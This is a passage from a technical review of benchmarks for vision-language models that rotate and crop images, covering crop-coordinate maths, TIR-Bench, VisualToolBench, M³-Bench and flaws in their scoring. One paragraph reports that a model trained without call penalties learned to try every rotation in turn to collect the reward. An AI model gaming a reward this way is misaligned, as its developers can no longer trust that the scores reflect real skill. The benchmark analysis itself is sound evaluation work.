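How many tools a task needs depends partly on how the harness divides up image operations. *VTC-Bench*, for example, lists "crop" and "zoom in" as separate tools, so cropping a word and enlarging it could count as two operations. Rotating and cropping count as separate operations under any reasonable division.

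### Moving the crop box with the image

HierText gives the position of each word in the original image. Rotating the image makes those coordinates wrong, so a benchmark builder who wants to check the model's crops has to rotate the coordinates too.

Image software usually measures *x* from the left edge and *y* downwards from the top. In an image of width *W*, a 90° counter-clockwise rotation moves the point (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, *W* − *x*). In a 1600×1200 image, for example, the top right corner, (1600, 0), moves to (0, 0), the top left corner of the new image.

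Suppose the word's box runs from (1000, 300) to (1024, 308). The transformations move it as follows:

| Transformation | Point (*x*, *y*) moves to | New size of the image | New box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° counter-clockwise | (*y*, *W* − *x*) | 1200×1600 | (300, 576) to (308, 600) |
| 180° | (*W* − *x*, *H* − *y*) | 1600×1200 | (576, 892) to (600, 900) |
| 270° counter-clockwise | (*H* − *y*, *x*) | 1200×1600 | (892, 1000) to (900, 1024) |
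| Horizontal flip | (*W* − *x*, *y*) | 1600×1200 | (576, 300) to (600, 308) |
| Vertical flip | (*x*, *H* − *y*) | 1600×1200 | (1000, 892) to (1024, 900) |

Subtracting a coordinate from the width or height reverses the order of the two edges, so the script has to sort them again to put the smaller number first. The formulas treat coordinates as positions on the edges between pixels. If the software numbers the pixels themselves from 0, *W* − *x* becomes *W* − 1 − *x*. Mixing up the two conventions shifts the box by one pixel, which is an eighth of this word's height.

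The correct box also depends on when the model crops. A model that straightens the image first should crop at the original coordinates, while one that crops first should use the rotated coordinates and then straighten the crop. Both orders produce the same readable word, but a scoring script that checks only against the original box will mark the second as wrong.

To avoid this, the harness can record which image each call applies to and convert every crop back to the original coordinates. In the software described in *Rethinking Multi-Image Re-Representation in Multi-Image Understanding* (2026), a crop call takes a target image as well as the four coordinates, so this is easy to record. For a 90° counter-clockwise rotation, the reverse formula converts (*x*, *y*) to (*W* − *y*, *x*), where *W* is still the width of the original. A crop from (300, 576) to (308, 600) then becomes a crop from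 (1000, 300) to (1024, 308) in the original. If the model crops its first crop, the harness has to add the first crop's offset before converting.

The measure of crop quality also needs to be chosen carefully. When Guo and colleagues trained their own model, they scored crops by intersection over union, the area shared by the crop and the target box divided by the total area the two cover, and penalised correct answers whose crop scored below 0.1. A 400×300 crop containing the whole 24×8 word scores 192 ÷ 120,000 = 0.0016, although it would enlarge the word fourfold when scaled to the width of the original image. To reach 0.1, a crop containing the whole word can cover at most 1,920 pixels, for example 76×25. If a crop that size is off by 12 pixels vertically, or 1% of the image height, it cuts off nearly half of the word.

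In the supplement to their paper, Guo and colleagues show a trajectory in which the model straightens the image, crops a long strip containing the tiny line, and answers correctly. They describe the crop as suboptimal and suggest that the model may be overly cautious. The caution may be sensible, because a tight crop can easily miss the target. For a benchmark, the share of the target inside the crop and the amount by which the crop enlarges it would be more informative than intersection over union.

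### Whether a crop adds detail

Cropping can recover detail that resizing removed, or it can only enlarge pixels the model already had. The 0.01% limit doesn't distinguish these cases because it applies to the text's share of the image, not its size in pixels.

A word at the limit measures 24×8 pixels in a 1600×1200 photo and could measure 60×20 in a 4000×3000 photo. Under OpenAI's older resizing rules, both photos shrink to 1024×768 and both words to about 15×5, so they look equally small in the full view. If the harness cuts the crop from the original file, the word in the larger photo becomes nearly four times as wide and high, with real detail, and is easy to read. The word in the smaller photo grows only to 24×8, and no tool can recover more detail than that.

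If the harness sends the 1600×1200 photo at full size, a crop adds no detail. Cropping and enlarging may still help. A 24×8-pixel word can fit inside a single 32-pixel patch, but after a fourfold enlargement it covers at least three, so the model has more visual tokens for the same pixels. A crop also removes the rest of the picture, so the model has less to search.

A builder can measure these effects by running each question three times without tools. In the first run, the model gets the full image as the harness normally sends it. In the second, it gets the right region, cut from the shrunken image and enlarged. In the third, it gets the same region at the same final size, but cut from the original file. The gain from the first run to the second comes from enlargement and easier search, and the gain from the second to the third comes from recovered detail. Guo and colleagues don't report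 image sizes or resizing limits for MVToolBench, so readers can't divide their scores this way.

### MVToolBench scores

These scores come from the same paper, so they should at least share a harness:

| | MVToolBench | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeVision-32B | 65.4 | 86.2 | 84.3 | 76.1 |
| CodeVision-7B | 60.1 | 83.7 | 75.6 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6 | 83.8 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
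| Qwen3-VL-235B | 30.1 | 85.9 | 84.3 | 76.6 |
| Thyme | 24.2 | 82.2 | 77.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.1 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 60.1 |

MVToolBench separates the models much more than the older benchmarks do. CodeVision-7B scores about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on V* but 27.5 points higher on MVToolBench. It beats its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by 9.1 points on V* and 42.0 on MVToolBench.

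That gain comes from both tools and training. Training on about 5,000 example trajectories raised the base model's score from 18.1 to 26.6, and reinforcement learning accounted for the rest. Without the reward for using the required tools, the score was 50.7, and without the penalties for wasteful or misplaced calls, it was 55.9. CodeVision was also trained on the same transformations as the benchmark, and partly on images from the same source, so part of its lead may come from familiarity.

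Guo and colleagues also don't say whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could use tools in this test, and they don't report results for the same model with and without tools. But access to code alone isn't enough for a high score, because Thyme writes code and scored only 24.2.

A single score doesn't show which step a model got wrong. CodeVision-7B missed about 40% of the questions, but it could have misjudged the orientation, cropped the wrong area, misread the text or miscounted letters. Without a count of each kind of error, nobody can tell whether better rotation or better cropping would raise the score more. The benchmark also has no easier images for comparison, because every MVToolBench image is both transformed and full of tiny text.

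### A two-by-two design

A builder can make that comparison by asking each question four times, with the image upright or transformed and the text large or small. With the invented scores below, all three models would get 30% on a benchmark like MVToolBench, which contains only transformed images with small text.

| Invented scores (%) | Upright, large text | Transformed, large text | Upright, small text | Transformed, small text |
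|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 85 | 35 | 30 |
| Model B | 90 | 40 | 80 | 30 |
| Model C | 90 | 80 | 80 | 30 |

Model A has trouble with small text and would benefit most from better cropping. Model B has trouble with orientation. Model C handles each difficulty well alone but fails when they occur together.

To detect a case like Model C, the builder can calculate the score to expect if the two difficulties were independent:

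expected score = (transformed, large) × (upright, small) ÷ (upright, large).

This gives 80 × 80 ÷ 90, or about 71%, for Model C, far above its actual 30%. It gives about 33% for Model A and 36% for Model B, close to their actual scores. Model C might rotate the image and then crop at coordinates from before the rotation, or run out of turns before it can do both, and its trajectories would show which.

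The four versions should contain the same text, because a difference in wording could be mistaken for an effect of text size. One way to make the large-text version is to give the model a perfect crop around the target, made in advance. In a 160×120 crop, the 24×8 word keeps the same pixels but covers 1% of the picture instead of 0.01%. If the model still fails when the crop is upright and enlarged, the text may be illegible in the original file, and the builder should check whether people can read it.

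Cropping to a region makes the text larger, but it also makes the search easier. A further run with the full image and the target's coordinates in the prompt would show how much of the difficulty comes from searching. The builder should also report the five transformations separately, because a vertical flip is much harder than a quarter turn for most models.

Scores from existing benchmarks can't fill the four cells because the benchmarks use different pictures and questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 83.8 on V*, which has upright images with small targets, and 32.6 on MVToolBench, which has transformed images with small text. Testing each model in all four cells with tools on and off would give eight scores per model, enough to tell whether the tools help with orientation, small text or both.

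### The tasks in TIR-Bench

*TIR-Bench* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 1,215 items across 13 tasks. Each task is supposed to require active work on the image, such as drawing lines on a geometry diagram, brightening a dark photo or comparing two pictures pixel by pixel. The table gives o3's scores with and without a code interpreter, and the highest score among the 18 models tested without tools.

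| Task | Items | o3 without code | o3 with code | Best without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions | 100 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 44.0 |
| Share of the image an object covers | 120 | 34.2 | 31.7 | 53.3 |
| Rotated text | 60 | 8.3 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 50 | 34.0 | 66.0 | 34.0 |
| Mazes | 120 | 29.2 | 42.5 | 35.0 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 30.8 |
| Word search (finding odd characters) | 100 | 4.0 | 64.0 | 12.0 |
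| Low-light photos | 50 | 28.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Instrument reading | 80 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| Spot the difference | 100 | 37.2 | 41.0 | 37.2 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 120 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 10.8 |
| Visual search | 120 | 47.5 | 57.5 | 58.3 |
| Rotation game | 75 | 33.3 | 77.3 | 33.3 |
| All | 1,215 | 26.9 | 46.0 | 28.9 |

Going by the answer types the paper lists for each task, there are 705 multiple-choice and 510 free-form questions. The paper reports 665 and 550, but those are the totals for its perception and reasoning tasks.

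For the rotated-text task, Li and colleagues chose 60 images from OCRBench and rotated half of them by 180°, a quarter by 90° and a quarter by 270°, without flipping any. The model has to detect the wrong orientation, correct it and read the text. For the rotation game, they rotated 75 pictures from CVBench, another collection of visual questions, by random amounts. The game has three levels of difficulty based on the size of the angle (they mention 5°, 10° and 15°). The model has to choose the rotation angle from a list, and random guessing would score 16%.

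Neither task is multi-tool in MVToolBench's sense, because each needs only rotation, though the rotation game may need it several times. The two tasks make up 11% of TIR-Bench's items, so a model's overall score is a poor measure of how it handles rotated images.

### What code added for o3

With the code interpreter, o3 rose from 5 to 32 correct answers out of 60 on rotated text, and from 25 to 58 out of 75 in the rotation game. These two tasks account for about a quarter of its overall gain, and the word search, where a few odd characters are hidden on a page of otherwise identical ones, accounts for another quarter. Tools helped much less with jigsaws and instruments, and slightly lowered the score for estimating an object's share of the image. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to the lack of a segmentation model, which would outline the object.

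OpenAI's smaller o4-mini improved from 8.3 to 53.3 on rotated text and from 26.7 to 52.0 in the rotation game. GPT-4.1 alone scored 11.7 and 22.7, compared with 63.3 and 46.7 when it used PyVision, a system that lets it write and run code. The gains are far larger than those on V*, and they appear with three models.

Li and colleagues ran the OpenAI models without tools through Microsoft's Azure, but ran those with the code interpreter through OpenAI's own API. If the two services resized images differently, that could explain part of the gap in results. A cleaner test would use the same service and change only whether the models can use the code interpreter.

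A correct answer in the rotation game also doesn't prove that the model judged the picture by eye. Tilting an image leaves blank corners, and a program can measure the angle from them. Li and colleagues don't mention removing these corners. In another task they describe, o3 couldn't solve a jigsaw by comparing the pieces visually, so it wrote a program that compared their edges and tried more than 36,000 arrangements. That is a legitimate way to solve a jigsaw, but someone building an orientation test may want to prevent models from using a program to measure the angle.

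### Trying every answer option

Li and colleagues used the rotation game to study how much instruction a model needs to use a tool well. The model either supplied the angle to a rotation function they provided or wrote the rotation code itself. They tried three prompts with each setup: the question alone, the question with a suggestion to use the tool, and an instruction to try the angles in the answer options and check the results. The harness kept returning rotated images until the model answered without making another call.

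Most models were most accurate with the third prompt. Overall, o3 did best, followed by o4-mini. This is the average number of calls per question:

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function: question only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Function: suggestion | 1.15 | 1.12 | 0.87 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Function: try the options | 4.68 | 4.29 | 1.09 | 2.87 | 3.59 |
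| Code: question only | 1.32 | 2.15 | 0.25 | 3.43 | 6.05 |
| Code: suggestion | 1.68 | 1.87 | 0.28 | 3.68 | 5.77 |
| Code: try the options | 3.95 | 4.07 | 0.21 | 2.68 | 5.76 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never used the rotation function when the prompt contained only the question, so a "with tools" score from that setting would measure performance without tools. Benchmark builders should therefore publish the exact prompt and the number of tool calls alongside the accuracy.

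Li and colleagues conclude that newer models make many more tool calls. This is true when the models write code, where o3 averaged about six calls with the plain question and GPT-4o averaged about two. But with the function and the third prompt, GPT-4o made more calls than o3 and was still less accurate, so the number of calls is a poor measure of skill.

Trying the options works because the model only has to recognize which rotated copy looks upright, rather than estimate an angle from a tilted picture. The rotation grid in RotBench used the same idea. Trying the options depends on the question listing the possible angles, which a user with a crooked photo can't do. The prompts also told the model to rotate the *original* image each time. If each call had rotated the previous output, the angles would have added up and the checks would have been wrong, so a harness has to make clear which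 image it will rotate.

During training, Guo and colleagues penalised a model for using more than one turn beyond the number of tools required, because otherwise it learned to try all the rotations in sequence to collect the reward for the right one. In one trajectory, a model trained without the penalties straightened the image on the first turn, kept rotating it and ended up with a wrong answer. But a model that tests several orientations and stops at the right one has solved the user's problem, so it is fairer for a benchmark to give full credit for the correct answer and report the number of calls separately.

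### The fine-tuning pilot

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to read rotated text. They made training sets of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 images from a public collection of text images. In the direct version, the model learned to produce the text from the rotated image. In the tool version, it learned to output the correct rotation angle and then read the text from the straightened image it received.

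The tool version did much better on the rotated-text task and improved with more data, while the direct version showed no such trend. Li and colleagues suggest that direct training on rotated text may have made the model lose some of its ability to read upright text. They didn't test that explanation, which would require scoring both versions on upright images before and after training.

The tool version also received more information, because its training data included the correct angle for every image. A fairer control would train the direct version to name the angle before reading, without giving it the straightened image. If that model matched the tool version, the gain would be due to the angle labels rather than the tool.

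The result is surprising because, in the fine-tuning experiment on RotBench, the same model never learned to tell 90° from 270° in photographs. The tool version must make that distinction to straighten a sideways page reliably. Text may show direction more clearly than photographs do. Li and colleagues also updated the whole model and used up to fifteen times as many images, which could also explain the difference. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know the accuracy of the predicted angles separately from the accuracy of the final text.

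### Are the tasks unsolvable without tools?

Li and colleagues write that they designed each task to be "unsolvable without a multi-step, tool-based strategy". For several tasks, this claim rested on the judgement of the people who wrote or selected the questions. It does not hold for rotated text, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly on 29 of the 60 images (48.3%) without any tools, only three fewer than o3 with code. DeepEyes, whose only tool is cropping, scored 41.7%.

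Three other tasks besides rotated text are exceptions. Grok-4 without tools estimated object shares better than o3 did with code (53.3 against 31.7), and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched o3 on low-light photos and scored slightly higher in visual search. The claim holds up better for the word search and the rotation game, where no model without tools came close to o3.

The low scores on rotated text may not be due only to rotation. Guo and colleagues tested models on OCRBench at the same three angles. Weighted by TIR-Bench's mix of angles, their results suggest scores of about 55% for GPT-4o, 69% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On Li and colleagues' 60 images, these models scored 10.0%, 25.0% and 48.3%. Li and colleagues may have picked harder images or marked answers more strictly. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also beat the 72-billion one, which scored 33.3%, so something other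 than reading ability may be affecting the results. Testing the models on the same 60 images upright would show how much of the loss comes from rotation.

The results from o3 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are compatible, because a tool can greatly help one model with questions that another can answer unaided. Whether a question needs a tool therefore depends on the model. Before calling a question tool-dependent, a benchmark builder should run it several times on a range of strong models without tools, and remove or label it if any of them reliably gets it right. The builder has to repeat this check as models improve.

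### Scores from 2026

Newer models have already made TIR-Bench less dependent on tools. Qwen gives these scores in its model card for Qwen3.5-27B, one of a family of open models from 2026:

| | TIR-Bench without code | TIR-Bench with code | V* without code | V* with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.3 | 59.8 | 89.0 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.0 | 55.5 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 42.5 | 53.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 |

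Without tools, the best of these models scores within four points of o3 with code. Code still adds 10.7 to 17.5 points on TIR-Bench, compared with 3.1 to 4.7 on V*, which fits both the old complaint about V* and the aim of TIR-Bench. These are the developer's own results, and the card doesn't break them down by task, so they don't show whether the models improved on rotated images. LLM Stats' *TIR-Bench*, a page that collects scores, lists 61.6% for the newer Qwen3.6 Plus. No MVToolBench scores appear to have been published for models released in 2026.

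### Answers too precise to see

Yang and colleagues tried to make tools necessary by asking for answers that people can't work out by eye. Their benchmark, CwI-Bench, has 30 kinds of task. In one group, a program applies a hidden geometric transformation to a photograph and the model has to recover its exact parameters. The typical tolerance is two pixels in an image 512 pixels wide, or a few percent for other quantities. The program discards any image whose correct answer isn't clearly different from a plausible guess made by eye. Many questions require several values, and getting any of them wrong scores zero for the whole question.

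Even so, GPT-5.6-luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, answered 25.0% of the questions correctly without tools and 43.0% with a Python interpreter. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 14.4% to 32.6%, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B barely changed, from 10.6% to 11.1%. DeepEyes, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, all trained to use image tools, scored about 2%. GPT-5.6-luna's score without tools is much lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's on TIR-Bench's rotated text, but it is too high to call the tasks impossible without code.

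This design is harder to apply to rotated documents. A question that asks for a page's tilt to the nearest tenth of a degree would almost certainly require a model to use code, but it would measure how well the model can write a program to estimate an angle. A person with a sideways receipt only needs the image straight enough to read.

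## Scoring long, open-ended tool use

A question about a single word has one right answer, which a program can compare with a key. But many realistic tasks end in a paragraph, a slide deck or a set of cropped pictures, sometimes after a dozen tool calls. A benchmark can score these tasks by the final answer, the sequence of tool calls, or the image each call produces.

Take a photo of a receipt lying on its side, with a total of 16 dollars in small print. The reference solution rotates the photo by 270° and crops the total. Five invented runs show where the scoring methods disagree:

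| What the model does | Answer | Calls match the reference | Image is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotates by 270°, crops the total, answers 16 | right | yes | yes |
| Rotates by 90°, then by 180°, crops the total, answers 16 | right | partly | yes |
| Rotates by 270°, crops the total, misreads it as 18 | wrong | yes | yes |
| Makes no calls and guesses 16 | right | no | no |
| Rotates by 270°, crops the wrong line, answers 18 | wrong | mostly | no |

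Scoring only the answer gives the guess full marks and doesn't distinguish the misread total from the misplaced crop. Scoring the calls penalises the second run, which did nothing wrong. Scoring the image gives the third run credit even though the user gets the wrong total.

Models often answer correctly despite misreading the image. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) found that a leading model had misread the image in 29% of its correct answers on a set of reasoning questions. Tool calls that look correct can be just as misleading, because in many of the runs that *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* examined, the answer didn't depend on the image the tool returned.

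### VisualToolBench: a checklist for each answer

*Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualToolBench, which scores answers. The Guo and colleagues who made MVToolBench are a different group. The first version of the paper, from 14 October 2025, called the benchmark IRIS, and the present name had replaced it by 24 October, so older references to IRIS mean the same tasks.

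The benchmark has 1,204 tasks, of which 603 are single requests and 601 are conversations of two to five turns. The tasks are spread almost evenly across science and engineering, medicine, finance, sports and general topics. The prompts never name a tool, so the model has to work out that a photo needs cropping or rotating.

Models get six tools. The most important runs Python code on images, and the others are a Python interpreter, a calculator, web search, a web page reader and a historical weather lookup. The harness allows 20 calls per task, though the human reference solutions usually need fewer than five. Guo, Tyagi and colleagues found that models couldn't see an image placed inside a tool's reply, so their harness sends each new image in an extra user message.

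People with expertise in each field wrote the tasks. For each one they supplied a reference answer, a chain of tool calls that reaches it, and a rubric, which is a checklist of things a good response should contain. There are 7,777 checklist items, or six to seven per task. The writer gives each item a weight from 1 to 5, and a judge model decides separately whether the response satisfies each item. The rubric score is

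rubric score = total weight of satisfied items ÷ total weight of all items.

Items with a weight of 4 or 5 are critical, and a response passes only if it satisfies all of them. The main result is the pass rate, the percentage of tasks passed.

In the paper's example, a user shows the model a pizza menu and asks for the price of a gluten-free 14-inch pizza with provolone, red sauce and olives. The correct price is 16 dollars, which is 13 for a one-topping pizza plus 3 for the crust. Gemini 2.5 Pro processed the image and used the calculator, but took the base price to be 14 dollars and answered 17.

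| Checklist item | Weight | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that this is a one-topping pizza | 3 | yes |
| Gives the base price as 13 dollars | 4 (critical) | no |
| Adds 3 dollars for the crust | 3 | yes |
| Gives the total as 16 dollars | 5 (critical) | no |
| Explains the calculation | 2 | yes |

The rubric score is (3 + 3 + 2) ÷ 17 = 0.47, and the response fails. Because of one wrong price, the model missed two critical items and lost 9 of the 17 points. The item about the base price is useful because it catches a model that reaches 16 by a wrong route. But it could also fail a response that gives only the correct total, which is all the user asked for.

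### Problems in the released rubrics

Tasks released by Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, show how uneven such checklists can be. One task asks about two parts in an engineering drawing, each 5/8 inch in diameter. The first checklist item, weighted 5, covers both diameters, and two more items, weighted 2 and 1, cover them again. Reading the two diameters is therefore worth 8 of the task's 22 points.

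The released data also marks some items as critical that don't qualify under the paper's rule. All seven items for the engineering drawing are marked critical, although only three have a weight of at least 4. An item of weight 1 in a question about blood types is also marked critical. Anyone who runs the benchmark from the released files has to choose between the marks and the weights, and using the marks makes it harder to pass.

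Some items don't include the answer the judge is supposed to check for. For one, the judge must decide whether the response identified the futures contract with the highest price in the older data, but the item doesn't name that contract. Without the reference answer or the image, the judge can only check that the response named a contract. Benchmark builders can avoid this by writing the expected answer into every item.

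### Pass rates at release

GPT-5 with extended thinking had the highest pass rate of the 16 models in the paper, 18.68%. GPT-5 in its other configuration passed 16.96%, and eleven models stayed below 10%. This is how three of the models did in each category:

| Category | Tasks | GPT-5 with thinking | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine details from several parts of an image | 281 | 22.4 | 16.0 | 16.2 |
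| Combine image tools with other tools | 322 | 29.2 | 21.1 | 18.5 |
| Ask for missing information, then answer | 198 | 10.1 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Follow changes across several images | 205 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| Answer a series of dependent questions | 198 | 13.1 | 11.6 | 8.8 |
| All | 1,204 | 18.7 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Tasks that mix different kinds of tools were easier for these models than tasks that mainly need several crops, so tool variety doesn't make the benchmark hard. In the third category, the first request is deliberately vague and the model has to ask a question before answering, so a low score there may have little to do with images.

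GPT-5 with thinking passed about 26% of the single-turn tasks and 11% of the conversations. Part of this gap comes from the pass rule, because failing any critical item fails the task, and more turns bring more critical items. A model with an independent 48% chance of passing each turn would pass 11% of three-turn conversations, so the lower pass rate doesn't prove that the individual turns are harder.

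Task selection also affects the ranking. Guo, Tyagi and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed it, so the three models' average pass rate on the responses used for this filter could be at most one third. GPT-5 wasn't part of the filter, so some of its lead over o3 may come from the choice of tasks.

### Perception errors and the effect of image tools

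Guo, Tyagi and colleagues sorted the errors of three models into four types:

| Share of errors | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | 71.7% | 78.0% | 82.1% |
| Reasoning | 11.6% | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| Calculation | 2.8% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Other | 13.9% | 4.0% | 6.7% |

The category of visual perception is too broad to guide improvements. A model that gets a menu price wrong may have cropped the wrong part of the menu, which calls for better tool use, or misread a good crop, which calls for better reading.

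To measure the effect of tools, Guo, Tyagi and colleagues ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 with a strong system prompt, with a weaker one, without the image tool, and without any tools. GPT-5's score fell by about 11% to 14% when they weakened the prompt or removed tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by 2.7% without tools. They suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on more tool use, while Gemini interprets images better unaided and loses accuracy through unnecessary tool calls.

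The discussion of this result doesn't specify whether the percentages are percentage points or shares of the original score. If GPT-5 lost 14 points, its pass rate would fall from about 17% to 3%, and nearly all its passes would have depended on tools. If it lost 14% of its score, it would still pass between 14% and 15% of the tasks. Gemini's gain would be either 2.7 points or about 0.3 points, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

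The paper's abstract extends the benefit to OpenAI's models in general, but GPT-5 is the only OpenAI model in this comparison. The other evidence is a correlation. Models that call tools more often tend to pass more tasks, but stronger models may simply do both. The pattern also doesn't hold within OpenAI's models, where GPT-5 passed more tasks than o3 with fewer calls (3,805 versus 6,004). GPT-5 needed fewer calls partly because it often put several image operations into one program.

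### The current leaderboard

Newer models have moved well past GPT-5. In autumn 2026, Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* page listed these models at the top:

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 26.9% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 18.7% |

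The text on the same page still lists GPT-5 with thinking as the top model, at 18.44%, so the ranking is safer to quote. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have no entry, although Scale Labs reports scores for both on other benchmarks. The leader here may not be the strongest model available.

The margins of error on the page don't all seem to measure the same thing. Muse Spark's ±2.82 is about what a sample of 1,204 tasks would produce, but GPT-5.4's ±0.13 is much too small for that and probably reflects only variation between repeated runs. The scores of the models in second to fifth place are close enough that their order could easily change on a different set of tasks.

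### OWLViz: short answers instead of checklists

Benchmark builders can avoid rubrics by writing questions with short answers, even when reaching the answer takes many steps. *OWLViz* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this with brief, unambiguous questions that require a mixture of close inspection of the image, web searches and specialised tools.

People answered 69.2% of the questions in *OWLViz* correctly, in under a minute each. In the 2026 version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues report 27.09% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model with good tools and more than a minute per question could exceed the human score, although the project page calls that score an upper bound. Because people missed nearly a third of the questions, the builders of a similar benchmark should check how many such misses come from bad questions or wrong answer keys.

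According to the project page, giving models tools raised their exact-match scores by only about 2 points. Exact match requires the answer to agree with the key. The best agent with tools scored 18.32%, while UI-TARS and ShowUI, two agents that operate a computer through its screen, scored zero.

The page also has a more lenient column, labelled "LM", which apparently counts answers that a language model accepted as correct. The agent DynaSaur scored 16.23% by exact match and 26.67% in this column. The screen-operating agents scored zero by exact match and up to 12.80% in the LM column. Changing the scoring method can therefore add 10 points or more, several times the reported gain from tools.

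### M³-Bench: comparing calls with a reference

Some tasks have no fixed answer. If a user photographs a shelf of groceries and asks what they cost online, the right answer changes from day to day, but the right tool calls stay the same. *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses on the calls. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools through programs called servers. Its 27 servers provide 232 tools, including maps, shopping sites, medical databases, image editing and office software.

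The 211 reference trajectories cover 28 kinds of task and contain 1,337 tool calls, or about six per trajectory. In one task, a user asks for a separate cutout of every animal in a picture. The reference trajectory starts with a call to an object detector, followed by four parallel crops for an elephant, a horse and two dogs. In another task, the model has to mark safety hazards in a photo of a building site and put the result into a slide deck.

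Zhou and colleagues produced the references by having one model attempt each task and another check the run, remove failed or unnecessary calls, and merge calls that could run at the same time. People then reviewed the result. In a blind comparison, 30 researchers preferred the cleaned-up trajectory to the original in 589 of 600 choices. This shows that the cleaning helped, but the reference may not be the only good way to do the task.

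A program then compares the model's calls with the reference:

1. It writes each call as text, including the name of the tool and its arguments.
2. A sentence encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, converts each call into a vector. The similarity of two calls is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical texts.
3. The program compares only calls to the same tool, and rules out pairs with a similarity below 0.6.
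4. It then pairs the calls one to one so that the pairs fit as well as possible overall.

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, does the last step. A simpler program might always take the most similar remaining pair, which is called greedy matching. The following example shows why this can go wrong:

| Similarity | Model's call 1 | Model's call 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference call 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
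| Reference call 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Greedy matching takes the 0.90 first, which leaves only the 0.10 for the other two calls and gives a total of 1.00. Optimal matching accepts 0.80 for reference call 1 so that it can use the 0.85 for reference call 2, and reaches 1.65. The 0.6 cut-off makes the difference even larger, because greedy matching would discard the 0.10 pair and count only one of the two required calls, while optimal matching would count both.

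Matching doesn't depend on when a call occurred, so a model that makes a bad call and later corrects it still gets credit. Its failed attempt counts only as an extra call.

### The metrics and the results

Zhou and colleagues calculate eight measures:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Recall | share of the reference calls that found a match |
| Precision | share of the model's calls that found a match |
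| Argument similarity | average similarity of the matches at 0.8 or above |
| Step coherence | falls if the model spreads the calls of one reference step over several steps |
| Merge purity | falls if the model puts calls from different reference steps into one step |
| Order consistency | share of matched pairs from different steps that are in the reference order |
| Task completion | judge models' rating of the plan, the tool use and the result |
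| Information grounding | judge models' rating of how many reference steps the model covered |

These are the scores for seven of the fourteen models, all from 2025:

| | Recall | Precision | Task completion | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.627 | 0.264 | 0.671 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.501 | 0.449 | 0.520 | 0.423 |
| Grok 4 | 0.465 | 0.387 | 0.664 | 0.411 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.481 | 0.238 | 0.652 | 0.395 |
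| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.535 | 0.333 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.287 | 0.103 | 0.551 | 0.247 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.193 | 0.480 | 0.412 | 0.205 |

GPT-5 made nearly 15 calls per task, more than twice as many as the reference, which explains its low precision. The metric doesn't distinguish useless extra calls from those that were another valid way of doing the work. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest precision because it made fewer than three calls per task and left most of the work undone.

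The published average appears to leave out task completion, since for every model in the table it equals the mean of the other seven measures. Those seven all depend on the reference trajectory, so the average measures similarity to the reference more than success. Ranking the models by task completion instead moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from second place to seventh, below GPT-5 Nano, whose published average is just over half of Gemini's.

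The published scores for argument similarity don't fit the measure's definition. The measure averages values that are all at least 0.8, yet the scores run from 0.011 to 0.583. Dividing each score by the model's recall gives values between 0.84 and 0.96, so Zhou and colleagues probably multiplied this measure by recall, as they state they did for the three measures of steps and order. Their conclusion that models have trouble with arguments may still be right, because a call with very wrong arguments isn't matched and so lowers recall. But the matched calls were mostly close to the reference.

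The same multiplication affects the claim that GPT-5 is best on all the structural measures. Without the multiplication, Gemini 2.5 Pro is ahead on step coherence (0.93 against 0.80), merge purity (0.85 against 0.72) and order consistency (0.50 against 0.46). GPT-5 leads in the published table because more of its calls were matched. But GPT-5 also had more matched calls to keep in order, so the corrected figures don't prove that Gemini plans better.

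### Different calls, same image

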